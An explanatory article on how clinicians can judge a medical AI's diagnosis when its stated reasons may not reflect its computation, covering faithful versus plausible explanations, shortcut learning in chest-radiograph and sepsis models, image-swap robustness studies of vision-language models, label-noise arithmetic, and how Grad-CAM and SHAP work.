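# Judging whether a medical AI's decision is valid when its stated reasons cannot be trusted

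## Asking a medical AI for its reasons

Medical AI systems take in information about a patient, such as an image, laboratory values or a typed question, and return a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs fit a large set of past examples. Nobody writes down the rules a network follows, and nobody can read them from its weights. Researchers have therefore built methods that attach an explanation to each decision, and newer systems write out their own reasons. But tests have often found that an explanation can sound right and have little to do with what the network computed. A clinician may then have to judge whether a decision is valid without relying on the reasons given for it. A valid decision is one that deserves action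 because it is correct, rests on proper evidence or comes from a reliable process.

Many clinicians are already in that position. In early 2026, 72% of the physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used at least one AI application in their practice. They used AI mostly for paperwork and literature summaries, but 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Use of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions, has grown faster. Its monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, which describes a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026. About 14% of the queries concerned diagnosis. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, as the Nonalgorithmic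 blog post *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out. The study counted questions but did not check whether the answers were right.

Patients also ask AI for medical explanations. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that a quarter had used a chatbot to work out what was causing their symptoms (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

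### A radiograph read as pneumonia

In a fictional but ordinary case, a 68-year-old man comes to an emergency department at night with a cough, a fever and some shortness of breath. The hospital's AI system classifies his chest X-ray as showing pneumonia. The clinician on duty looks at the same image and sees a faint shadow low in the right lung, which could be infection, fluid from a failing heart or nothing much. No radiologist will see the image before morning, and the clinician must decide now whether to start antibiotics.

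To judge a medical AI's diagnosis, a clinician can compare it with their own reading, based on the image and an examination of the patient. The patient's later course will give some evidence of whether the diagnosis was right. The system may also offer reasons, and it has a track record, meaning its measured performance on past cases.

The clinician's own reading is the only one of these checks that does not depend on the system or its developer. But the clinician consulted the system because that reading did not settle the matter. Clinicians probably often use these tools where their own judgement is weakest as a check on the answer. Nonalgorithmic reports that between 35% and 88% of the OpenEvidence questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine.

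The patient's outcome will be known too late to help with tonight's decision. It can also mislead, because a patient who recovers on antibiotics may have had a viral infection that would have cleared without them.

The track record has the great advantage of existing before the patient arrives, but it describes other patients. A clinician who knows that the system read 90 of its last 100 films correctly still does not know whether it has read this one correctly. The record may also be limited. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. A device can have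 good accuracy figures without any such trial, but accuracy on stored images is weaker evidence.

That leaves the system's stated reasons, which are appealing because they are available immediately and concern the individual patient. If the stated reason is a shadow in the right lung, the clinician can look at the shadow again, and can reject the answer if the reason turns out to be a pacemaker wire.

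*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines software in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when the patient may be in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers on their own recognise about three quarters of these arrests. On past calls the software had recognised more of them, and faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts recognised no more arrests than dispatchers who did not. They knew how well the software had performed but still rarely acted on its alerts adequately. The alert did not show which part of the conversation had triggered it or how confident the system was, so a dispatcher had no easy way to judge it with a caller on the line. The missing reasons may not fully explain the dispatchers' distrust, since the software also raised many false alarms, which Amann and colleagues name as another possible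 cause.

### Two families of system

How one asks a system for its reasons depends on what kind of system it is.

A *classifier* sorts inputs into categories. In the pneumonia case, it would take the radiograph as a grid of brightness values, pass these through many layers of arithmetic and produce a number between 0 and 1, say 0.87, which the screen presents as the probability of pneumonia. If the number exceeds a threshold someone chose in advance, the clinician sees an alert. The classifier uses no sentences at any stage, and the number it produces is not a reason.

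Some products for chest radiographs also mark a place on the image. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes one, cleared in September 2026, that detects suspected abnormalities in the chest and shows where they are. Such a mark is a second output and doesn't explain the detection, because it shows where the software places the abnormality but not which features of the image led to that result.

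The other family produces text. A *language model* writes a passage one fragment at a time, computing each fragment from all the text before it. A *vision-language model* does the same with an image among its inputs, so it can receive the radiograph and return a paragraph such as "There is an opacity in the right lower lobe. Pneumonia is likely. Consider antibiotics." In June 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, Aidoc's software for drafting report text from chest radiographs (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own report-drafting software in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not authorize the software's sale.

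Systems that write text are in one respect harder to judge than classifiers. When a classifier gives only a number, readers ask why, but a fluent report already seems to explain the decision because it reads as if a radiologist had looked at the image, noticed something and drawn a conclusion.

### Three ways of putting the question

*Computing an explanation from outside.* A classifier cannot explain its own output, so a second program does. This program analyzes how the output depends on the input and returns a heatmap over the radiograph, or a list of features with a score for each. Many of these programs build a much simpler model that imitates the classifier, then present the simple model's workings as the explanation. Amann and colleagues warn that the imitation may be poor for some inputs and that, even where its answers match, it is not guaranteed to use the same features as the classifier.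 A related method searches for a counterfactual, a changed input that would have led to a different decision ("without this shadow, the output would have been *no pneumonia*"). People find counterfactuals easy to follow, but useful ones can be hard to find and can take a lot of computation.

*Reading the chain of thought.* Many language models write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. For the radiograph, it might discuss the shadow, the fever and the size of the heart, compare infection with fluid, and conclude that the patient has pneumonia. The model computes its answer partly from this text, so the chain of thought can influence the answer, unlike an explanation computed afterwards, though it may not have done so in a given case.

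The clinician can ask a follow-up question, such as why the model chose pneumonia and not heart failure. The model will nearly always give a sensible reply, but it generates that reply as new text from the radiograph, the conversation so far and the new question. The reply may draw on whatever produced the first answer, or it may equally be the kind of explanation found in a good textbook.

Chains of thought and replies to follow-up questions are both *self-reports*, statements a model produces about its own reasoning. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the instruments researchers use to score a model's clinical reasoning. It treats what they score as *expressed* reasoning, the reasoning a response displays. A coherent rationale does not establish how the model arrived at its response.

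### Faithful, plausible, complete

The terms for this distinction come largely from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized other researchers in the field for conflating two properties of explanations.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually produced the decision. For example, a heatmap that highlights the shadow in the right lung is faithful if the classifier's output of 0.87 came from the pixels of that shadow.

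An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the system returns "opacity in the right lower lobe with fever, typical of bacterial pneumonia". A clinician will find that convincing even if the opacity had no effect on the output.

It is easy to design a system to give plausible explanations that are faithful to its actual reasoning only by luck. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, justifies each decision of another model. The generator learns how human explanations sound. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A clinician reading a well-written radiology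 draft is in a similar position.

Medically sound reasoning is only limited evidence of how a model reached its answer. MedR-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues review, compares a model's written reasoning with reference reasoning from 1,453 published patient cases. A model can write medically sound steps and do well on this comparison even if some other process produced its answer.

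The remaining term, *complete*, means that an explanation leaves out no factor that influenced the decision. Suppose the 0.87 came partly from the shadow and partly from a small marker that one X-ray machine prints in the corner of its films. A heatmap that highlights only the shadow is accurate but omits the marker, which the clinician would most want to know about. Amann and colleagues warn that someone can deliberately craft an explanation that reflects the decision process with high accuracy and looks trustworthy but leaves parts of the process out. A vendor could use such an explanation to make a product appear fairer than it is.

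### Shortcuts and perturbation tests

A marker in the corner of an image could affect a diagnosis of pneumonia if it shows that the image came from a portable machine, which staff wheel to patients too ill to walk to the radiology department. Those patients are more likely to have pneumonia, so the marker would be correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, and a network that used it would score better than one that did not. A feature like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it, is called a *shortcut*.

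Shortcuts also occur in real systems. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. A 2021 investigation found that the model relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test for it. Such an alert presents the clinicians' own suspicion as a prediction. Hackstadt's piece is a student's opinion essay and describes the investigation only briefly, but the mechanism is clear enough, and clinicians could not have discovered it from the alert itself.

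One way to look for a shortcut is a *perturbation test*, in which the tester changes the input or the reasoning text and observes whether the decision changes. For example, the tester can cover the marker and run the radiograph again. If the output drops from 0.87 to 0.40, the marker mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version for testing explanations, called erasure. The tester deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks as most important and expects the decision to change, or deletes the least important parts and expects it to stay the same. With a chain of thought, the tester can alter a sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. These tests don't require access to the network's internals, but they do require running the system repeatedly on altered inputs, which a researcher can usually do and a clinician on a night shift usually cannot.

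### What "cannot be queried reliably" means

A medical AI can answer questions about its reasons and still be impossible to query reliably. This happens when nothing guarantees that the answer describes the computation and the clinician has no independent view of that computation. Both conditions are necessary, because a guarantee would let the clinician trust the explanation, and an independent view would let the clinician check it against the computation. In the pneumonia case, the clinician has neither a guarantee nor an independent view.

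Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning by reading it, however closely, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. A reader's approval shows only that the explanation seems plausible.

A clinician can still check a good deal of an AI system's written answer. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), an essay by an emergency physician, lists what to verify: whether the cited sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, whether the model has interpreted them correctly, whether the conclusion follows from the evidence taken together, and whether it suits the patient. These checks get slower and harder in that order, and all are worth making. But they only test whether the answer is medically sound, and a clinician could complete them all without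 learning whether the cited evidence had any part in producing it.

Even if the medicine is sound, it matters whether the stated reason drove the output when the clinician wants to count the system as a second opinion. For example, the written reason might be the shadow in the right lung. The clinician looks again, sees the shadow, and feels more confident. If the shadow drove the output, two readers have examined the same evidence and reached the same view, which is worth something. But if the marker drove it, only the clinician has examined the lung, and they feel more confident because the system fluently restated their own uncertain impression.

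Like an AI, a radiologist who explains a reading may be rationalising, and no one can inspect the radiologist's brain. Jiang and colleagues concede that the tools medical schools use to grade reasoning generally assume that what trainees write is a meaningful account of how they think, and that this assumption was under strain well before language models existed. The difference between a colleague and an AI is one of degree, but it is large, because a clinician shares a training and a kind of mind with the radiologist and has some sense of how radiologists go wrong. Most people would not suspect a colleague of diagnosing pneumonia from a mark in the corner of the film. Responsibility also falls differently. In a 2024 policy that Ashoo discusses, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US physicians, acknowledged that a physician may be unable to explain how an AI system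 reached its recommendation, but still held the physician accountable for the resulting harm.

Some explanations may still be accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a strictly faithful one will probably never exist, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. A heatmap method might be good enough for one classifier on clear films but worthless on faint shadows. The clinician in the emergency department is looking at a faint shadow, and nothing on the screen indicates whether the heatmap is reliable for it.

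## Correct, well grounded, reliable: what a valid decision can be

A clinician who stops relying on the system's reasons still needs to know what would make its answer good enough to act on. "Valid" can mean three things here, and an answer can be valid in one sense but not in another.

A decision is *correct* if it agrees with the patient's true condition. For the 68-year-old man in the emergency department, that is whether he has pneumonia. Since nobody can observe the true condition directly, researchers score a system against a *reference standard*, a diagnosis or label that they treat as the right answer. It might come from a later CT scan, a laboratory culture or a radiologist's report.

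A decision is *well grounded* if the system reached it from evidence that bears on the question, not from a shortcut. The output of 0.87 is well grounded if it came from the shadow in the man's lung, but not if it came from the portable machine's marker, even if he does have pneumonia.

A decision is *reliable* if the process behind it is right at a known, high rate on cases of this kind. Reliability is a property of the process, so a single film cannot establish it. The rate has to be known because a clinician has no more reason to trust an excellent system that nobody has tested than an untested poor one. It also has to come from similar cases, since a rate measured on clear daytime films may not hold for faint shadows at night.

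### Right and wrong answers, good and bad grounds

Correctness and grounds vary independently, which gives four possibilities for a film that the system reads as pneumonia.

| | The shadow produced the output | The marker produced the output |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has pneumonia | Right answer on good grounds | Right answer on bad grounds |
| The patient does not have pneumonia | Wrong answer on good grounds (the shadow was fluid from a failing heart) | Wrong answer on bad grounds |

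Clinicians are used to wrong answers reached on good grounds. A radiologist who mistakes fluid for infection on a poor film has made a reasonable error, and colleagues would not stop consulting them because of it. A right answer reached on bad grounds is harder to notice because it counts as a success in an accuracy score. Accuracy is the share of cases in the top row of the grid, regardless of column.

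A process can therefore be reliable even if most of its right answers rest on a shortcut, provided that the shortcut keeps occurring together with the disease. The grounds still matter, for two reasons. First, shortcuts fail all at once. If the hospital buys a portable machine with a different marker, every answer that depended on the old marker is in doubt the same day. Second, a shortcut often gives the clinician no new information. The marker reflects only how ill the man looked to the staff, which the clinician already knew, so an answer based on it may be right more often than not and still add nothing to the clinician's judgement.

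### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

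The project also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but when the researchers showed them the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, according to the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. They also tend to seek care sooner, as Caruana (2017) points out in *Transparent ML*.

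Where such a prediction falls in the grid depends on the question. If the question is whether an asthmatic patient will die under the care asthmatics usually receive, "low risk" is right, and the evidence supports it. But the hospital wanted to know whether it could safely send the patient home. For that question, "low risk" is dangerously wrong, because the low death rate came from treatment that patients would not get if they were sent home. Caruana (2022) makes the same point in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* about a later model of the same data. That model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

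Asthma is medically relevant to pneumonia, so it is not a typical shortcut, but the model used it in the wrong direction for the decision at hand. The usual accuracy test could not have revealed this. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the asthma pattern would have improved the score.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they had found the pattern only by reading a different model, and they worried that they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers instead used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight they could change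 by hand.

### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the source of the film

The asthma pattern at least had a medical explanation. In 2020, several research groups published classifiers that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way to find out what the networks had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

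The training data made shortcuts almost inevitable. The 112,120 radiographs without COVID-19 came from one US hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and other online images. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as lettering style or patient position, was therefore enough to tell the two groups apart. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek explained that a system trained on such data can "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

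The researchers also built a second dataset, with both kinds of film from a single region of Spain, and trained networks on each dataset separately. On new films from the sources they had trained on, the networks reached an AUC of about 0.99. On films from the other dataset, their AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.76. Since 0.5 is chance, the networks lost roughly half their advantage over guessing.

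Heatmaps suggested that the letters marking the left or right side of the body had influenced the network's output. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the positive film fell by a factor of about 280, far more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. The output still corresponded to a probability of about 99%, so the letters were only one of several influences, which also included the height of the patient's shoulders in the image.

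The poor results on unfamiliar films exposed some of these shortcuts, but testing a system at another hospital does not always do so. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative films in much the same way in both datasets, so a network that relied on positioning would have kept part of its advantage. The networks could also recognise a patient's sex on films from either source, which would help if more men than women had the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The exact share is uncertain, but a good result at a second hospital is still much weaker evidence of good grounds than of reliability.

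Few patients are likely to have been harmed. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that hospitals probably rarely or never used such classifiers clinically, since they had a laboratory test.

### Swapping the radiograph

Vision-language models can be right on bad grounds in an even simpler way, by answering from the wording of the question without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in eight systems with public weights. Five received a radiograph and a question. Two language models received only the question, as controls. The eighth, a set of simple classifiers built on a fixed image network, received only the radiograph.

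The test consisted of 2,548 yes-or-no questions. In 452 of them, the finding asked about was present, and a radiologist had marked its location with a box. Another 1,400 used a mix of films with and without the finding. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the film, and most of these sentences contained a deliberate error.

Lotfinia and colleagues then kept each question about a finding, such as pneumonia, fixed and replaced the radiograph with another patient's. In a *same-label swap*, either both radiographs show the finding or neither does. In an *opposite-label swap*, only one of the two shows it. A system that reads the finding from the image should keep its answer after a same-label swap and change it after an opposite-label swap.

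The researchers measured what share of a system's originally correct answers changed under each swap, then subtracted the same-label figure from the opposite-label figure, because a system could change its answers often for reasons unrelated to the finding. A perfect reader of films would score 100, and a system that always gave the same answer would score 0. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the label changed and 25.7% when it did not, a difference of 22.7 points.

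| System | Input | Accuracy on all questions | Answers changed, same-label swap | Answers changed, opposite-label swap | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
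| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifiers | Image only | 72.2% (1,852 questions) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

(Gemma's figures do not subtract exactly, because it left some questions unanswered.)

LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medical images, answered yes to every question it answered. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when the finding changed. The other three vision-language models did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new film made the opposite answer correct.

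MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% overall without receiving any image, ahead of two systems that had the radiograph. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat every vision-language model that used the image. It did so because it answered "yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings, and always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on these 452. On the 1,400 mixed questions, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "no".

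The systems that used the image did gain some accuracy from it. For the questions that require the radiograph, Lotfinia and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Gemma-4-26B, the best of the vision-language models, scored 63.4%, about 10 points more than MedGemma-27B-text.

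A system can use the image and still not be well grounded. The researchers matched the replacement films only on the finding in question, so the films could also differ in other findings, in devices such as pacemakers and in how staff took them. A system whose answer changes with the label may be responding to one of these differences instead of the finding. When the comparison included only films taken from the same direction, the systems that used the image still passed, so direction is unlikely to explain the whole result.

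Another test hid the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three vision-language models that used the image changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of their correct answers. The image-only classifiers changed 6.3%, although they were the most accurate on questions about findings. A low figure is hard to interpret, because evidence may remain visible outside the marked region. Two radiologists who took the same test changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers, so careful human readers also differ a great deal. The systems' confidence did not help to identify the well-grounded answers. Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence averaged 82.3% for correct answers that depended on the marked region and 93.5% for those that did not.

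The same two radiologists read 200 films, half of which showed the finding, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists saw the films at a higher resolution, which may account for part of the gap. On a separate set of 80 films that all showed the finding, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering yes, while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. A claim that a system outperforms radiologists therefore means little unless we know how many of the films were normal.

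### The same weakness in commercial models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested no closed commercial systems, but *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had tested several: OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also tested the open-weight DeepSeek-VL2. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*.

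One test used 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image, mostly because it refused to answer, as a clinician would want.

The answer options seem to have supplied part of the missing information. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, the level expected from guessing. They suspect that the models had learned which diagnoses tend to appear together and which is usually right, or had memorised some of the questions, many of which are online.

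Gu and colleagues also ran a test much like the opposite-label swap. In 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and most other models declined by similar amounts. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder. But this test and the swaps support the same conclusion, and they cover very different models.

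Two models can also reach the same score on different grounds. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist compared two training methods that both produced 63% accuracy on a benchmark of questions about medical images. A model trained on text alone kept 81% of its performance when given blank images. Anyone comparing the two models only by their accuracy scores would have missed this.

### Why the outcome may not settle the question

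Accuracy on stored cases can mislead. A patient's outcome comes too late to help in judging the decision for that patient, and it is often poor evidence for judging decisions about later patients.

Treatment changes the outcome, so checking predictions against outcomes can be misleading. The "low risk" predictions for asthmatic patients would have looked excellent against the hospital's death records because treatment had reduced those deaths. A correct prediction can also look wrong. If a system correctly warns that a patient is likely to die, and the patient lives because the team responds with intensive treatment, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. To separate the prediction from the effect of treatment, researchers would have to vary treatment at random, which Caruana and colleagues note is usually unethical.

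Hospitals also test some patients more thoroughly than others. Imagine that a system reads 1,000 films, of which 100 show pneumonia. It flags 80 of these and misses 20. Every flagged patient gets a CT scan, but only one in 20 of the others does. On average, the scans will reveal the 80 cases that the system caught and just one that it missed. Based on the hospital's records, the system appears to catch 80 out of 81 cases, or 99%, when it actually catches 80%.

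Training data also reflect doctors' decisions about which tests to order. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues analysed, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. Their model learned that patients with a zero were at lower risk, presumably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. This helps predict deaths, but it makes the prediction depend partly on a judgement the clinician is still making.

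Finally, experts may disagree about what the patient had. The two radiologists who read the 200 films in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues gave the same answer on 81% of them. Three radiologists agreed much less on the harder set of 80 films, scoring 0.268 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Disagreement of this kind means that some of the labels used to score medical AI are wrong. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the labels for most questions came from a program that extracted findings from radiologists' written reports, so both the radiologist and the program could introduce errors. Laboratory tests also miss cases, and the 2020 review *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19* reports that the standard PCR test detected only 71% to 80% of infections. Researchers who score an imaging system against such a test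 will count some of the system's correct detections as mistakes.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect for yes-or-no questions. Let *a* be the system's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong, and assume that the labelling errors are random and unrelated to the system's own. The system scores a point if it is right and the label is right, or if it is wrong and the label is wrong in the same way. So

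measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If a system has a true accuracy of 0.95 and the labels are wrong 10% of the time, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. A perfect system would score 0.90.

Random label errors also make good and bad systems look more alike, because they multiply every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. With 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points appears as a gap of 8. Random errors therefore do not explain the radiologists' lead in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues. If one label in ten had been wrong at random, the true accuracy of the radiologist who scored 86% would have been 95%, and that of the best system, which scored 73%, would have been about 79%. The true gap would have been 16 points, compared with the measured 13.

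However, labelling errors are often not random, which can make a score too high. A system trained on labels from the same program that labels the test cases can learn the program's mistakes. In the extreme case, it reproduces every label, so if 10% of the labels are wrong, it will score 100% with a true accuracy of 90%. The system that is right 95% of the time scores only 86%, so a hospital that chose between them by score would buy the less accurate one.

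### Checking the answer oneself

The clinician can also judge the answer directly, by reading the film and examining the patient. The usefulness of this check depends on how good the clinician is at the task compared with the system.

Suppose the system is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, the clinician is right on 98% of easy films, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree on an easy film, the clinician is right about 84% of the time and should normally keep to their own reading. The check works well here, but the system adds little beyond a reason to look again.

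The check is weakest on hard films, where the system could help most. The same clinician might be right on only 70% of them. Agreement then raises the chance that the answer is correct from 90% to about 95%. But when they disagree, the system is right in 79% of cases, so a clinician who overruled it each time would usually make things worse. If the clinician does no better than chance, agreement adds nothing.

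These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the clinician's and the system's errors are unlikely to be independent. A faint shadow that looks like infection can mislead both, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. A clinician who sees the system's answer before looking at the film is not giving an independent opinion either.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A clinician may overlook a hairline rib fracture but see it at once when the software marks the place. A clinician may also forget a dangerous drug interaction but can easily look it up once the software flags it. In such cases the system can add a great deal, and the clinician can still verify the result. This works best when the system reports a finding. If it reports that a film is normal, there is no place to mark, and the clinician can only read the whole film again.

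The man with the cough is not one of the easy cases to check, because a mark on the image would only point to the shadow that the clinician has already seen and could not interpret.

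## Heatmaps and feature scores: explanations computed from outside

Heatmaps are the usual explanation for images, and feature scores for data in columns, such as blood results. The conclusions a reader can draw from either depend on how the explanation program computes it.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced one of the most common methods in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The method works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM uses the last of these layers, where the patterns are most complex and the grid still corresponds to places in the image.

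For the radiograph from the emergency department, the program would take these steps:

1. It runs the film through the network and records the raw pneumonia score *y* (before conversion to a probability) and the feature maps *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on.
2. For every cell of every feature map, it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which *y* would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over all the cells of a map. The average is that map's weight, *w*.
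4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero.
5. It stretches the resulting grid to the size of the film and colours it.

In symbols, for feature map *k* and the cell in row *i* and column *j*:

*w*ₖ = average over all cells of ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Suppose one map responds to hazy texture, with a value of 0.9 over the shadow and a weight of 2. Another responds to sharp printed edges, with a value of 0.8 over the corner marker and a weight of 0.5. The heat is 1.8 at the shadow and 0.4 at the marker, so the shadow appears much brighter. A third map might respond to an enlarged heart, which suggests heart failure, and have a negative weight. Step 4 sets its cells to zero, so the clinician doesn't see this evidence against pneumonia.

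Grad-CAM's heatmap is also coarse. In one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last grid had 14 × 14 cells. On a film 42 centimetres wide, each cell would be 3 centimetres wide. Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes, but a clinician wants to know what the network would decide if the shadow were not there. Covering each part of the film in turn and rerunning the network could show this, but it takes many runs, while Grad-CAM needs only one run forwards and part of one backwards.

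### How Shapley scores divide up a prediction

Feature scores often come from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its output for a baseline, such as an average patient.

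Let *v*(*S*) be the output when the features in the set *S* have the patient's values and all the others have baseline values. With *n* features, the score of feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ over all sets *S* without *j* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The formula looks worse than it is. Imagine switching the features from baseline to the patient's values one at a time, and noting how much the output moves when *j* is switched. The score is the average of that movement over every possible order.

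The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give more than a million. Programs therefore estimate the scores from a sample of these sets, which can still be slow. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), Jin, Li and Hamarneh report that one such method took about 34 minutes per brain scan, compared with 0.6 seconds for Grad-CAM.

### Two models with the same scores

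Two invented models predict a patient's risk of dying from an infection using two features: whether the patient is confused and whether the patient has high blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen. Model A gives a risk of 0.8 only if the patient has both, while Model B gives 0.8 if the patient has at least one.

| Lactate | Confused | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
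| Normal | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| High | No | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Normal | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| High | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

One patient has both high lactate and confusion, and a baseline patient has neither. In model A, switching lactate from the baseline value to the patient's value adds nothing if done before switching confusion and 0.6 if done after, so lactate's average contribution is +0.3. In model B, switching lactate adds 0.6 if done first and nothing if done second, so the average is again +0.3. Confusion also scores +0.3 in both models, by the same arithmetic.

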